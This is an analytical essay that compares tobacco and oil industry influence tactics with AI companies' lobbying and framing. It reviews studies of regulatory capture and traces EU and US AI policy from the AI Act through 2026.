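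Historians can describe all this because they have the companies' own files. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) recounts that someone leaked a few thousand secret documents in 1994, and that a legal settlement with 46 states released millions more in 1998. The files show that executives privately accepted the research they disputed in public, which the wording of an advertisement can't show. They also let researchers identify front groups, organisations that an industry funds or directs but that present themselves as independent. Apollonio and Bero (2007) used the files to study one called "Get Government Off Our Back".

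### How the funding drops out of sight

Even when a study discloses that a company paid for it, readers may not find out if the people who quote the study leave that out. *Standardised tobacco packaging* examined the campaign against plain cigarette packs in Britain. Of 42 research reports from tobacco companies and less active organisations they funded, 41 named their source of funding. When campaigners cited research that tobacco companies had paid for, they acknowledged the funding in 6 of 20 citations in press releases and 4 of 35 in lobbying letters. An official who read only the letters would have thought the evidence was much more independent than it was.

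Authors can also leave out their own industry ties. McDonald, McCausland and colleagues (2023), in *Smoke and mirrors?*, asked experts in tobacco control to name researchers who might not be declaring their interests properly. They took the ten people named most often and compared the declarations in 553 of their papers with what was known about their funding in the three years before each paper. A third (183) had a complete declaration, 282 had an incomplete one and 88 had none. The ten were chosen because experts suspected them, so the figures show that journals sometimes miss undeclared interests, but not how common the problem is. Six of the ten received tobacco money only indirectly, for instance through a foundation funded by Philip Morris International.

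Sources like these can reach regulators. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to regulate electronic cigarettes and asked for comments on limiting flavours. Hemmerich and colleagues (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, examined the key comments on flavours and found that opponents of regulation relied more on sources that had not been peer-reviewed and whose authors had conflicts of interest. A weak source can still reach a true conclusion, but an agency that has to read many comments may not have time to find out which sources are weak.

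The tobacco industry still courts trusted professionals. In 2024, Philip Morris International (PMI) sponsored courses that the medical education company Medscape ran for doctors, and about 16,000 doctors and other health workers took part. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Companies Targeting Health Professionals* reports that Medscape's website credited an "independent educational grant", while an internal document called the material the "PMI curriculum". Medscape ended the arrangement after doctors protested.

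The same page lists the R Street Institute, which praised JD Vance's speech on AI, among think tanks with tobacco funding. The institute favours light regulation of many industries, so this doesn't discredit its views on AI, but it shows that a friendly think tank can be useful to both tobacco and AI companies without either having to create it.

### ExxonMobil's choice of words

ExxonMobil expressed more doubt about climate change in its advertising than in its research and internal documents. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about four in five of its peer-reviewed papers and internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 per cent of its editorial-style advertisements in *The New York Times* did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. The company suggested that only Mobil,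 which merged with Exxon in 1999, had promoted doubt. Supran and Oreskes replied that the merged company's advertisements had also promoted it.

Open doubt became rarer from the mid-2000s. To find out what replaced it, Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, used software to compare 76 advertisements with 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers. The software picked out words that were unusually common in one set after allowing for its length. These are some of the counts:

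| Term | Advertisements | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| "Climate risk" and close variants | 26 | 0 |
| "Consumers" | 21 | 0 |
| "Demand" | 40 | 21 |
| "Carbon dioxide" or "CO2" | 138 | 1,053 |
| "Fossil fuel" | 9 | 144 |

Supran and Oreskes argue that the word "risk" made something already happening sound like only a possibility. The words "demand" and "consumers" presented the public's need for energy as the cause of the problem and the company as meeting that need. Tobacco companies had similarly shifted responsibility to smokers.

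Some of the difference comes from the kind of document, since scientists writing to one another about the atmosphere will naturally mention carbon dioxide more often than an advertisement does. Comparing the companies' advertisements is more revealing. Mobil's used "risk" or "risks" three times and "global warming" 21 times. After the merger, ExxonMobil's used "risk" or "risks" 46 times and "global warming" twice. ExxonMobil's also named Stanford University, home of a climate and energy project that the company sponsored, 14 times, while Mobil's never did. Stanford's name served much the same purpose in these advertisements as the list of medical schools had in Mississippi.

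AI companies also favor the word "risk", and De and colleagues found that these companies spread responsibility among users, governments and civil society. Whether the word is evasive depends on what people already know. Nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction, so "risk" describes that possibility accurately. But AI models already produce false information and biased results, and a company that calls these "risks" uses the word much as ExxonMobil did.

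### Whose statements reached the news

The sociologist Rachel Wetts studied 1,768 press releases about climate change from 1985 to 2013 (Climate Social Science Network, *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds*, 2020). She used plagiarism-detection software to find out which ones had been taken up in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. According to Brown University's article of the same title (2020), about 14 per cent of the releases that opposed climate action received coverage, compared with 7 per cent of those that supported it. Coverage went to 16 per cent of releases from business coalitions and trade associations and 9 per cent of those from other organisations. The figure was only 2.9 per cent for organisations specialising in science and technology, though this group included IBM as well as scientific academies.

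Only one release in ten opposed action. If all the others had supported it, then out of every 1,000 releases, 14 from opponents and 63 from supporters would have received coverage. Opponents would have written 10 per cent of all releases but 18 per cent of those covered. Wetts attributes the difference to reporters' habit of always including an opposing voice. Opposition may also have been more newsworthy because it was rarer. The software could not detect whether an article that repeated a company's words agreed with them.

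Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, counted people instead of press releases. They compared 386 prominent contrarians, who reject mainstream conclusions about climate change, with the 386 most-cited climate scientists, and counted the articles that featured each group:

| Comparison | Contrarians | Scientists |
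|---|---|---|
| All outlets, 386 people in each group | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 386 people in each group | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 224 published researchers in each group | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The contrarians' lead of 49 per cent came from blogs and smaller news sites, and was partly due to how Petersen and colleagues chose them. The list of contrarians included politicians and business people, and many were on it because they were already well known as conference speakers or as subjects of a website that tracks climate disinformation. Among people who had published research, the scientists led by 38 per cent in the mainstream outlets. But the scientists' work had been cited 7.6 times as often, so the contrarians still received far more attention than their research would have brought them.

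News coverage of AI is similar in that reporters quote companies more than anyone else, but the charge of false balance is harder to apply. Petersen and colleagues could cite research that found only 2 to 3 per cent of climate researchers unconvinced, so giving both sides equal time misled readers. AI researchers have no comparable consensus about extinction risk. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, disagree about it, and a reporter who quotes one against the other is describing a real disagreement in the field.

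### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding universities gave tobacco companies a better public image, influence over what universities did, influence over the questions scientists studied, and a way to find academics who would support them. The two researchers looked for the same benefits among 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The data come from the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. In the table, "any tie" means a research grant or award, support as a student, or a job, including an internship. In the smaller figure in each cell, professors whose ties could not be established count as having none.

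| Professors | Direct funding from a technology company | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (29%) | 84% (47%) |
| Those working on AI | 58% (36%) | 88% (56%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 58% (39%) | 97% (65%) |

The most striking figure, 97 per cent, is 32 of 33 people. Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify another 16 researchers who had written about ethics, so the true share is between 65 and 98 per cent, which is high in any case. However, direct funding was as common among professors who wrote about ethics as among AI professors generally, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out their potential critics for grants. The figures also date from 2020, before ChatGPT and the enormous investments that followed.

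A more serious limitation is that the study counts ties without examining what the professors concluded. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94 per cent of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. Abdalla and Abdalla have no equivalent figure for AI. They argue that people who need grants will drift towards questions that the funder likes. They do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics, and they think most researchers are well-intentioned.

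They do give individual examples that are close to borrowed authority. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. A former member of Google's policy and public relations staff described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google also once questioned a campaign group's work because a rival, Oracle, was paying for it, so the company accepted that funding can be a reason to doubt someone's work.

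Academics who read early drafts objected that peer review would catch any bias. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that peer review in medicine did not stop the tobacco companies. They concede that the four universities they studied are unusually rich and prestigious. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette makers, and that it is easier to show that smoking killed someone than that an algorithm damaged a democracy.

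They also say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because readers who felt it took conflicts of interest more seriously. The drawback of this framing is that a reader who already thinks of AI companies as cigarette makers may not notice where the evidence is weaker.

### Calls for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares arguments instead of funding. It says that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all delayed action by demanding more evidence, and that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can be used to do the same.

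They print three quotations with the subject removed and ask readers to guess which is about AI. In the first, from 1965, a cancer doctor tells Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In the second, from 1990, Fred Singer calls climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, from a 2024 letter opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, members of Congress complain of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

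The quotations sound alike, but whether each one is reasonable depends on the evidence available when it was said. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas as of 2024 no AI model had caused a mass-casualty disaster. Casper and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context, and that warning applies to their guessing game.

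Casper and colleagues' main argument doesn't depend on the quotations. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how developers work. A ban on using AI to screen job applicants would be substantive, while a duty to report serious incidents is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to report, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, such as registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess them and protecting whistleblowers. They counted only one, a national institute for AI safety, as fully in place in the United States by February 2025.

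Developers might object that 15 duties would be a heavy burden, or that they would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that the reports would lead to stricter rules only by persuading legislators. The first answer is weaker than the second. A company can stop voluntary work when it becomes expensive, so it may still have a good deal to lose from a legal duty.

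Casper and colleagues also found undisclosed interests behind one prominent call for evidence, an article by 17 academics titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Five of the 17 had unlisted ties to companies that regulation might affect. They included Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up came up in the fight over SB 1047. A note added in October 2024 said that several of the writers had unlisted affiliations, but not which ones. Casper and colleagues reported no such ties for the other 12, and the article also called for incident reporting and a registry, which a pure delaying tactic would probably have left out.

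A practical test is whether the people who ask for evidence also support rules that would produce it. Casper and colleagues quote Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as an example of the evidence-based position, but he met this test in 2025 by signing a law that requires two of the measures on their list, safety plans and incident reports. Chris Lehane's proposal to the White House does much worse, because it would have let companies choose whether to share information.

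### What the files might show

The tobacco comparison is strongest when it is about methods, because a method can mislead people whether or not the product turns out to be dangerous. If lawyers choose which studies to fund, the results will give a distorted picture even of a harmless product. But much of the anger at tobacco companies comes from knowing that they were wrong and knew it. Neither is established for AI companies that dismiss the risk of extinction, because the science is unsettled and few of their internal documents are public.

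It is hard to tell why companies make voluntary agreements without seeing their documents. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a planning document written in 1989 for a large British tobacco company. The document shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work, and promoted them to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Nobody has produced a similar document about the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in 2023. It is reasonable to suspect the same motives, but companies can also make voluntary promises because they intend to keep them.

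Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some early emails public. In one from May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. This fits what Altman was saying publicly that year, but a single email from before OpenAI existed can't show what its executives believed once they had a product to sell.

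Tobacco and oil companies expressed more worry in their private documents than in their advertisements. AI companies might similarly be withholding test results that show danger, or the gap might run the other way, with executives privately doubting the catastrophes they warn about. METR made one of the few direct comparisons of private and public accounts when it read Anthropic's confidential report on AI-assisted research, and it found a small gap. The lawsuit that four non-profit groups filed in November 2026 could force the companies to hand over much more private material if it proceeds far enough.

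### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

The tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 wanted smokers to stop worrying. Some AI executives instead announce the danger themselves, which critics regard as marketing. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch presents this strategy as new. It does differ from the 1953 approach, but the tobacco industry also provides a closer precedent.

In 2009, Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the law, although its main rivals opposed it. Ten years earlier, the company had acknowledged on its website an overwhelming scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. Public health groups supported the law too, so the alliance was a good example of Bruce Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

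*Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique published that year, shows what a cigarette company could like about the law. The law stops states and cities from setting their own standards for how companies make and label cigarettes, except for fire safety. Before issuing a rule, the FDA has to consider whether the rule is technically achievable and whether it would encourage smuggling, and a company can sue over either point. Rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because restrictions on advertising and new products would help the brand that already led the market.

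The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a respected scientific body that advised the US government on health, to report on tobacco products that might be less harmful. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* uses the industry's files to describe how Philip Morris, preparing for regulation, approached the institute's committee on the advice of lawyers and consultants. The company argued that the committee should hear from everyone with a stake, as similar committees in Canada had done. The committee invited several tobacco companies to contribute. The companies were satisfied with the report and planned how to use its principles for regulation, which now carried the institute's name.

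Several actions by AI companies resemble this history. Altman's 2023 proposal for licences could have favoured a market leader in the same way. But the campaigns that play down risk are the closest match. Lehane and Leading the Future want federal rules to replace state ones, which *Compromise or Capitulation?* calls a key strategy of the tobacco industry. It points out that only the absence of a federal law allowed states to require cigarettes that are less likely to start fires. Anthropic, which warns about AI more loudly than most of its rivals, instead endorsed a state law in California.

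The precedent also differs from AI in two ways that support part of Kayser-Bril's claim. First, Philip Morris admitted the danger only after decades of denial, when courts had forced the industry to open its files, while some AI developers warned about their technology before they had anything to sell. Second, a model that can find serious flaws in software is valuable to customers for the same reason that it is dangerous, whereas making a cigarette deadlier does not make it more appealing.

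Philip Morris supported the law but did not control what happened next. The FDA used its new powers to regulate electronic cigarettes in 2016, and in 2022 it proposed to ban menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars. Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* reports that the agency received 246,808 comments on the two proposals. Form letters made up 97 per cent of the menthol comments, and roughly 46 per cent of those letters contained material traceable to tobacco companies. The companies were now borrowing the names of ordinary citizens, and the Biden administration put off its decision.

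## Do these framings change policy?

The form letters about menthol cigarettes may not have caused the Biden administration's delay. The decision fell in an election year, and some civil rights groups feared that the police would use a ban against Black smokers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research that found mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. Anyone who claims that AI companies' framing changes policy also has to rule out other causes.

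### When a rule matches a company's wishes

The policy agenda is the set of problems and remedies a government is seriously considering at a given time, and agenda-setting is influence over what gets onto it. A company that can choose which question the government considers may not need to win the argument about it. In the example of the health minister, the half-quotation put the testing rule on the agenda instead of the untested software.

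*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company has not captured policymakers if it lobbies successfully for a good rule or benefits from a bad rule it had no part in.

Many people in AI use "regulatory capture" to mean established companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers companies that lobby to weaken or prevent rules. The narrower idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies it to new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear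 and legislation, and argues that the resulting laws tend to protect the biggest firms.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose work they adapted, has argued that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The likelihood ratio that Goldman used for experts shows why. The weight of a match depends on:

P(rule matches the request, if the company influenced it) ÷ P(rule matches the request, if it did not)

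Suppose the company that misquoted the minister asks the regulator to exempt small hospitals from testing, and the regulator does so. If the hospitals wanted the exemption too, it might have been 90 per cent likely with the company's influence and 60 per cent likely without it, which makes it only 1.5 times as likely with that influence. If nobody else wanted it, and its chance without the company's influence was 5 per cent instead of 60, it was 18 times as likely with that influence. An unusual request that turns up in a law is therefore much better evidence of the company's influence than a popular one.

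Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to "make clear that open-source software is out of scope" of its planned AI Act. The final law exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, and Yew and Judge treat this as the exemption Google had requested. But the exemption doesn't apply to high-risk systems, forbidden uses or systems with transparency duties, so Google got less than it asked for. Other organisations, including the non-profit Creative Commons, also wanted protection for open-source developers. Google may well have helped bring about the exemption, but the similarity between its request and the final law is weak evidence that it did.

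### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues tried to count instances of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, sponsorship of research and "revolving door" appointments, in which people move between government and industry. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that people used to justify the behaviour.

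The sample has two parts. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and took 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The table gives the share of articles that carried each of four arguments:

| Argument | 25 articles shared by researchers | 75 Reuters articles | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
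| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% | 16% |
| Rules are red tape | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Competitiveness comes first | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Rules are inconsistent | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The Reuters figures are the better guide, because people worried about capture picked the other articles. Even the Reuters articles do not represent AI news in general. Birhane and colleagues found candidates partly by searching titles for company names and words such as "antitrust", then selected the articles that were about regulation.

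Relying on one news agency also affects the count. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Companies were surely lobbying throughout those months, but a wire service that reports announcements and summits will seldom see it. The count therefore reflects what Reuters covered more than how often companies used each method.

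Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one mechanism in common for 44 and none in common for 35. Perfect agreement is hard to reach with 27 labels to choose from and often several per article, but complete disagreement on more than a third of the articles is harder to excuse. The readers then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on, which left 249 instances. Discussion can catch details that one reader missed, but it can't show whether a different team would have reached the same result.

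One of the labels, "government adopting industry framing", also assumes that officials got their positions from industry, which is part of what a study of influence would need to prove. The readers applied it when officials repeated industry positions. It appeared alongside the argument about competitiveness in eight articles, but a finance minister may care about competitiveness without being influenced by a company like Google.

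Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show what effect the mechanisms had on regulation. They did observe that complaints about red tape tend to come before senior officials openly call for deregulation. The University of Edinburgh's news item about the research, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, described the complaints as "setting the stage" for those calls. That claim is slightly stronger because it suggests the complaints help bring about the calls, when an official who already wants to deregulate may simply begin with the milder phrase.

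### What commenters send to regulators

Public comments allow a more direct test, since they show what companies told the government in writing. Before making a rule, a US agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and considers them. Agencies also ask for information before proposing anything.

Legal scholar Wendy Wagner used "information capture" to describe the advantage well-resourced companies gain by giving an agency more technical material than anyone else can match. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, their submissions should contain a lot of evidence. Tran and colleagues collected comments from 40 dockets (the public files on proposed rules and requests for information) at 10 federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages. They used an AI model to extract the citations, and about four in five of its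 extractions matched those of human readers.

The table is based on their statistical estimates. The first column of figures gives the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length, calculated from their published results. The other columns show how often each group cited a type of source compared with businesses. An asterisk marks figures that are not statistically distinguishable from those for businesses.

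| Who commented | Citations per comment | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited sources less than any other kind of organisation did, and they mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control through information. They also point out that these citation habits fit badly with companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy.

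Wagner's point is about volume, which a comparison of equal-length comments might miss. A company could cite little per page and still overwhelm an agency with thousands of pages. But the raw totals show the same pattern. Businesses filed the most comments, 709, yet cited only 748 research works, compared with 1,302 for civil society groups and 1,146 for universities.

The row for trade associations is more worrying. These groups, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations argue in the language that agencies use. Companies often challenge rules in court, so an agency may pay particular attention to a legal argument. Anyone who looked only at comments under companies'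 own names would underestimate what the industry submits.

Citations also don't capture information that only a company has. A developer can describe its own test results without citing anything, or leave them out. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named "information management", which usually means withholding important facts, as a way that AI companies influence policy. Only one expert mentioned swamping officials with information. Tran and colleagues' results fit this well, since a company whose advantage comes from what it keeps private would not need to cite much.

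Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own material. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. This contradicts a statement elsewhere in their paper that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, though, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed.

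The study can't show whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Even a regulator quoting a comment would be weak evidence that the comment had an effect. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court, so regulators sometimes use commenters' names to add authority to their own decisions.

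### What policy experts told interviewers

The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think tank employees, but nobody working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other form of influence. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence through academics in 10. The interviewer had shown the experts a list of possible mechanisms, which probably made them more likely to mention the ones on it.

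The experts described arguments that the industry also makes in its public campaigns, especially that rules would help China and that safety and innovation are opposites. They also described less obvious methods. One AI ethics researcher said that developers' focus on text and images distracts from police and military uses of the same models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, which they know far better than legislators do.

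Seven interviews covered status. One expert thought elected officials copied executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Both sides benefit when they appear together, because the executive borrows the politician's official standing and the politician looks modern.

Most of the experts nevertheless did not believe companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. When they worried about capture, most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Both sources count against the theory that developers warn about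 AI mainly to obtain protective regulation. Dickinson's worry could still be justified, because expensive rules can favour large firms that never asked for them.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also use their safety work to argue against binding rules. Yew and Judge describe how developers make two claims that support each other. Developers present their tests as rigorous, which makes it seem safe to rely on a company's voluntary promise to add safeguards if a model passes a danger threshold. They also call the science of testing "nascent", which makes a law based on it seem premature. Governments and companies then fund more research on testing, and the resulting expertise makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

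Writing about California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, Anthropic called the immaturity of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point about immature testing to the US government in 2023.

The two claims are compatible up to a point. A company can replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature may take years to correct one it has written into law. But this supports a flexible law rather than no law. Anthropic's sentence allows for such a law, and the company endorsed one in California the following year.

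Yew and Judge show that companies have used the argument, but not that it changed a vote. They do not claim that the safety methods fail or that the companies are insincere. They compare outside evaluators to the credit rating agencies that gave banks favourable ratings while being paid by them. This comparison fits paid auditors better than it fits unpaid evaluators such as METR.

Voluntary safety work may also have supplied some of the law's content. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Several large developers already had them. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want laws to copy their existing practices, since complying would then cost them little extra while their competitors had to catch up. If so, companies helped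 to define what counted as a reasonable rule, even though they did not stop regulation.

### The EU, from the AI Act to "simplification"

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act concentrated on risky uses, such as software for choosing job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, EU lawmakers hurried to add rules for models that can do many kinds of work. ChatGPT's release explains this change better than any company's framing does, because the draft barely covered the kind of AI that millions of people had just started using.

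In autumn 2023, while von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement and urging lawmakers to pass the act, France, Germany and Italy were trying to weaken part of it. They proposed codes of conduct for the most general models instead of binding duties. France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser, and he lobbied for a provision that would have spared the company from some requirements. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up his case independently.

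This influence came from money and personal connections as well as public argument. One expert said that 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. But France had its own reasons to protect a national company from American competitors, so its position might have been much the same without Cédric O. The lobbying also failed to achieve its main aim, since negotiators agreed in December 2023 on binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful.

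The official language had changed by February 2025. At the AI summit in Paris, von der Leyen promised to cut red tape on the same day that JD Vance attacked excessive regulation. The Commission also announced that day it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law website, described this decision as troubling so soon after Vance's speech and questioned whether the Commission was following the American agenda.

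The speech can't have been the cause, because the Commission doesn't write its annual work programme in a day. Broader American pressure might have contributed, since Donald Trump had already been back in office for three weeks. The Commission explained that it foresaw no agreement on the directive. European politicians were also worried about slow growth. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had published a report on competitiveness for the Commission that criticised the burden of EU regulation. His name gave the case for simpler rules more authority than any technology company could have given it.

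It's hard to tell from the phrase "red tape" whom von der Leyen was listening to, because businesses of every kind have used it for generations. A specific request is easier to trace. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months, as part of a package to simplify digital laws.

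Birhane and colleagues see the Commission's turn to simplification as uncritical acceptance of the industry's demands. The delay does resemble what the companies had requested, and the change of position within four months suggests that pressure may have mattered. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, and the Commission gave this as its reason for the delay. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies could be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. If that were true, industry influence would also have contributed to the late standards, but so far it is one person's suspicion.

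Geopolitics gave each of these arguments more force. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safeguards and winning the AI race, which he considers mistaken because the resulting dangers are shared. Europe's fear of falling behind the United States and China would have existed without a lobbying campaign, but it made officials more receptive to one. Legal scholar Anu Bradford, cited in Verfassungsblog, attributes the dominance of American technology companies to factors such as Europe's fragmented market and its bankruptcy laws. If she is right, weaker AI rules will do little to close the gap.

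### The United States, from hearings to a ban on state laws

ChatGPT's sudden success put AI on the agenda, and companies and academics then competed to suggest remedies. In May 2023, Sam Altman and Gary Marcus urged senators to create a licensing agency, but Congress didn't create one. The White House first obtained voluntary commitments, and that October President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

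OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a new federal safety institute study their models. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes this as proof that companies had persuaded the government to follow their lead. It contrasts the agreements with the industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047 that summer. The contrast is real, but it doesn't prove persuasion. Developers had the models and much of the expertise, and the new institute had no power to demand access, so it would have needed their cooperation whatever officials believed.

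The next change resulted from the 2024 election, which Trump won. He revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. According to Birhane and colleagues, Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump, so money from the industry may have played some part. But AI was a minor issue for most voters, and Trump was reversing many of Biden's policies at once.

In May 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The industry had a favourable administration and a well-rehearsed argument about conflicting state laws, but it still lost. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) describes how the plan collapsed after the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections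 for privacy and for children online. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Blackburn gave more weight to the harm technology companies had already done to children than to the argument about innovation.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law, though Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI rules. Congress remained divided on whether federal rules should override state ones, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported.

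### What changed in 2026

By spring, the administration was taking contradictory positions on AI regulation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, from May 2026, reports that federal officials had pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. Meanwhile, the White House was considering government reviews of powerful models before their release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked.

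*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in officials' views to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Until then, they had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's warning has changed US policy. The administration was fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, so the officials had no obvious wish to agree with the company. Their change of mind is therefore stronger evidence than an ally's agreement would have been.

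It is less clear that the framing changed policy. Anthropic had issued warnings for years without swaying this administration, so Mythos's abilities probably mattered more than the wording. At about the same time, David Sacks, who had called such warnings fear-mongering, also left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March.

Members of Congress began combining safety rules with the industry's preferred language. In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following month, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill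 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising to regulate "without undermining American innovation" and to keep the country "the global leader in AI". The bill's summary also refers to avoiding a patchwork of state rules.

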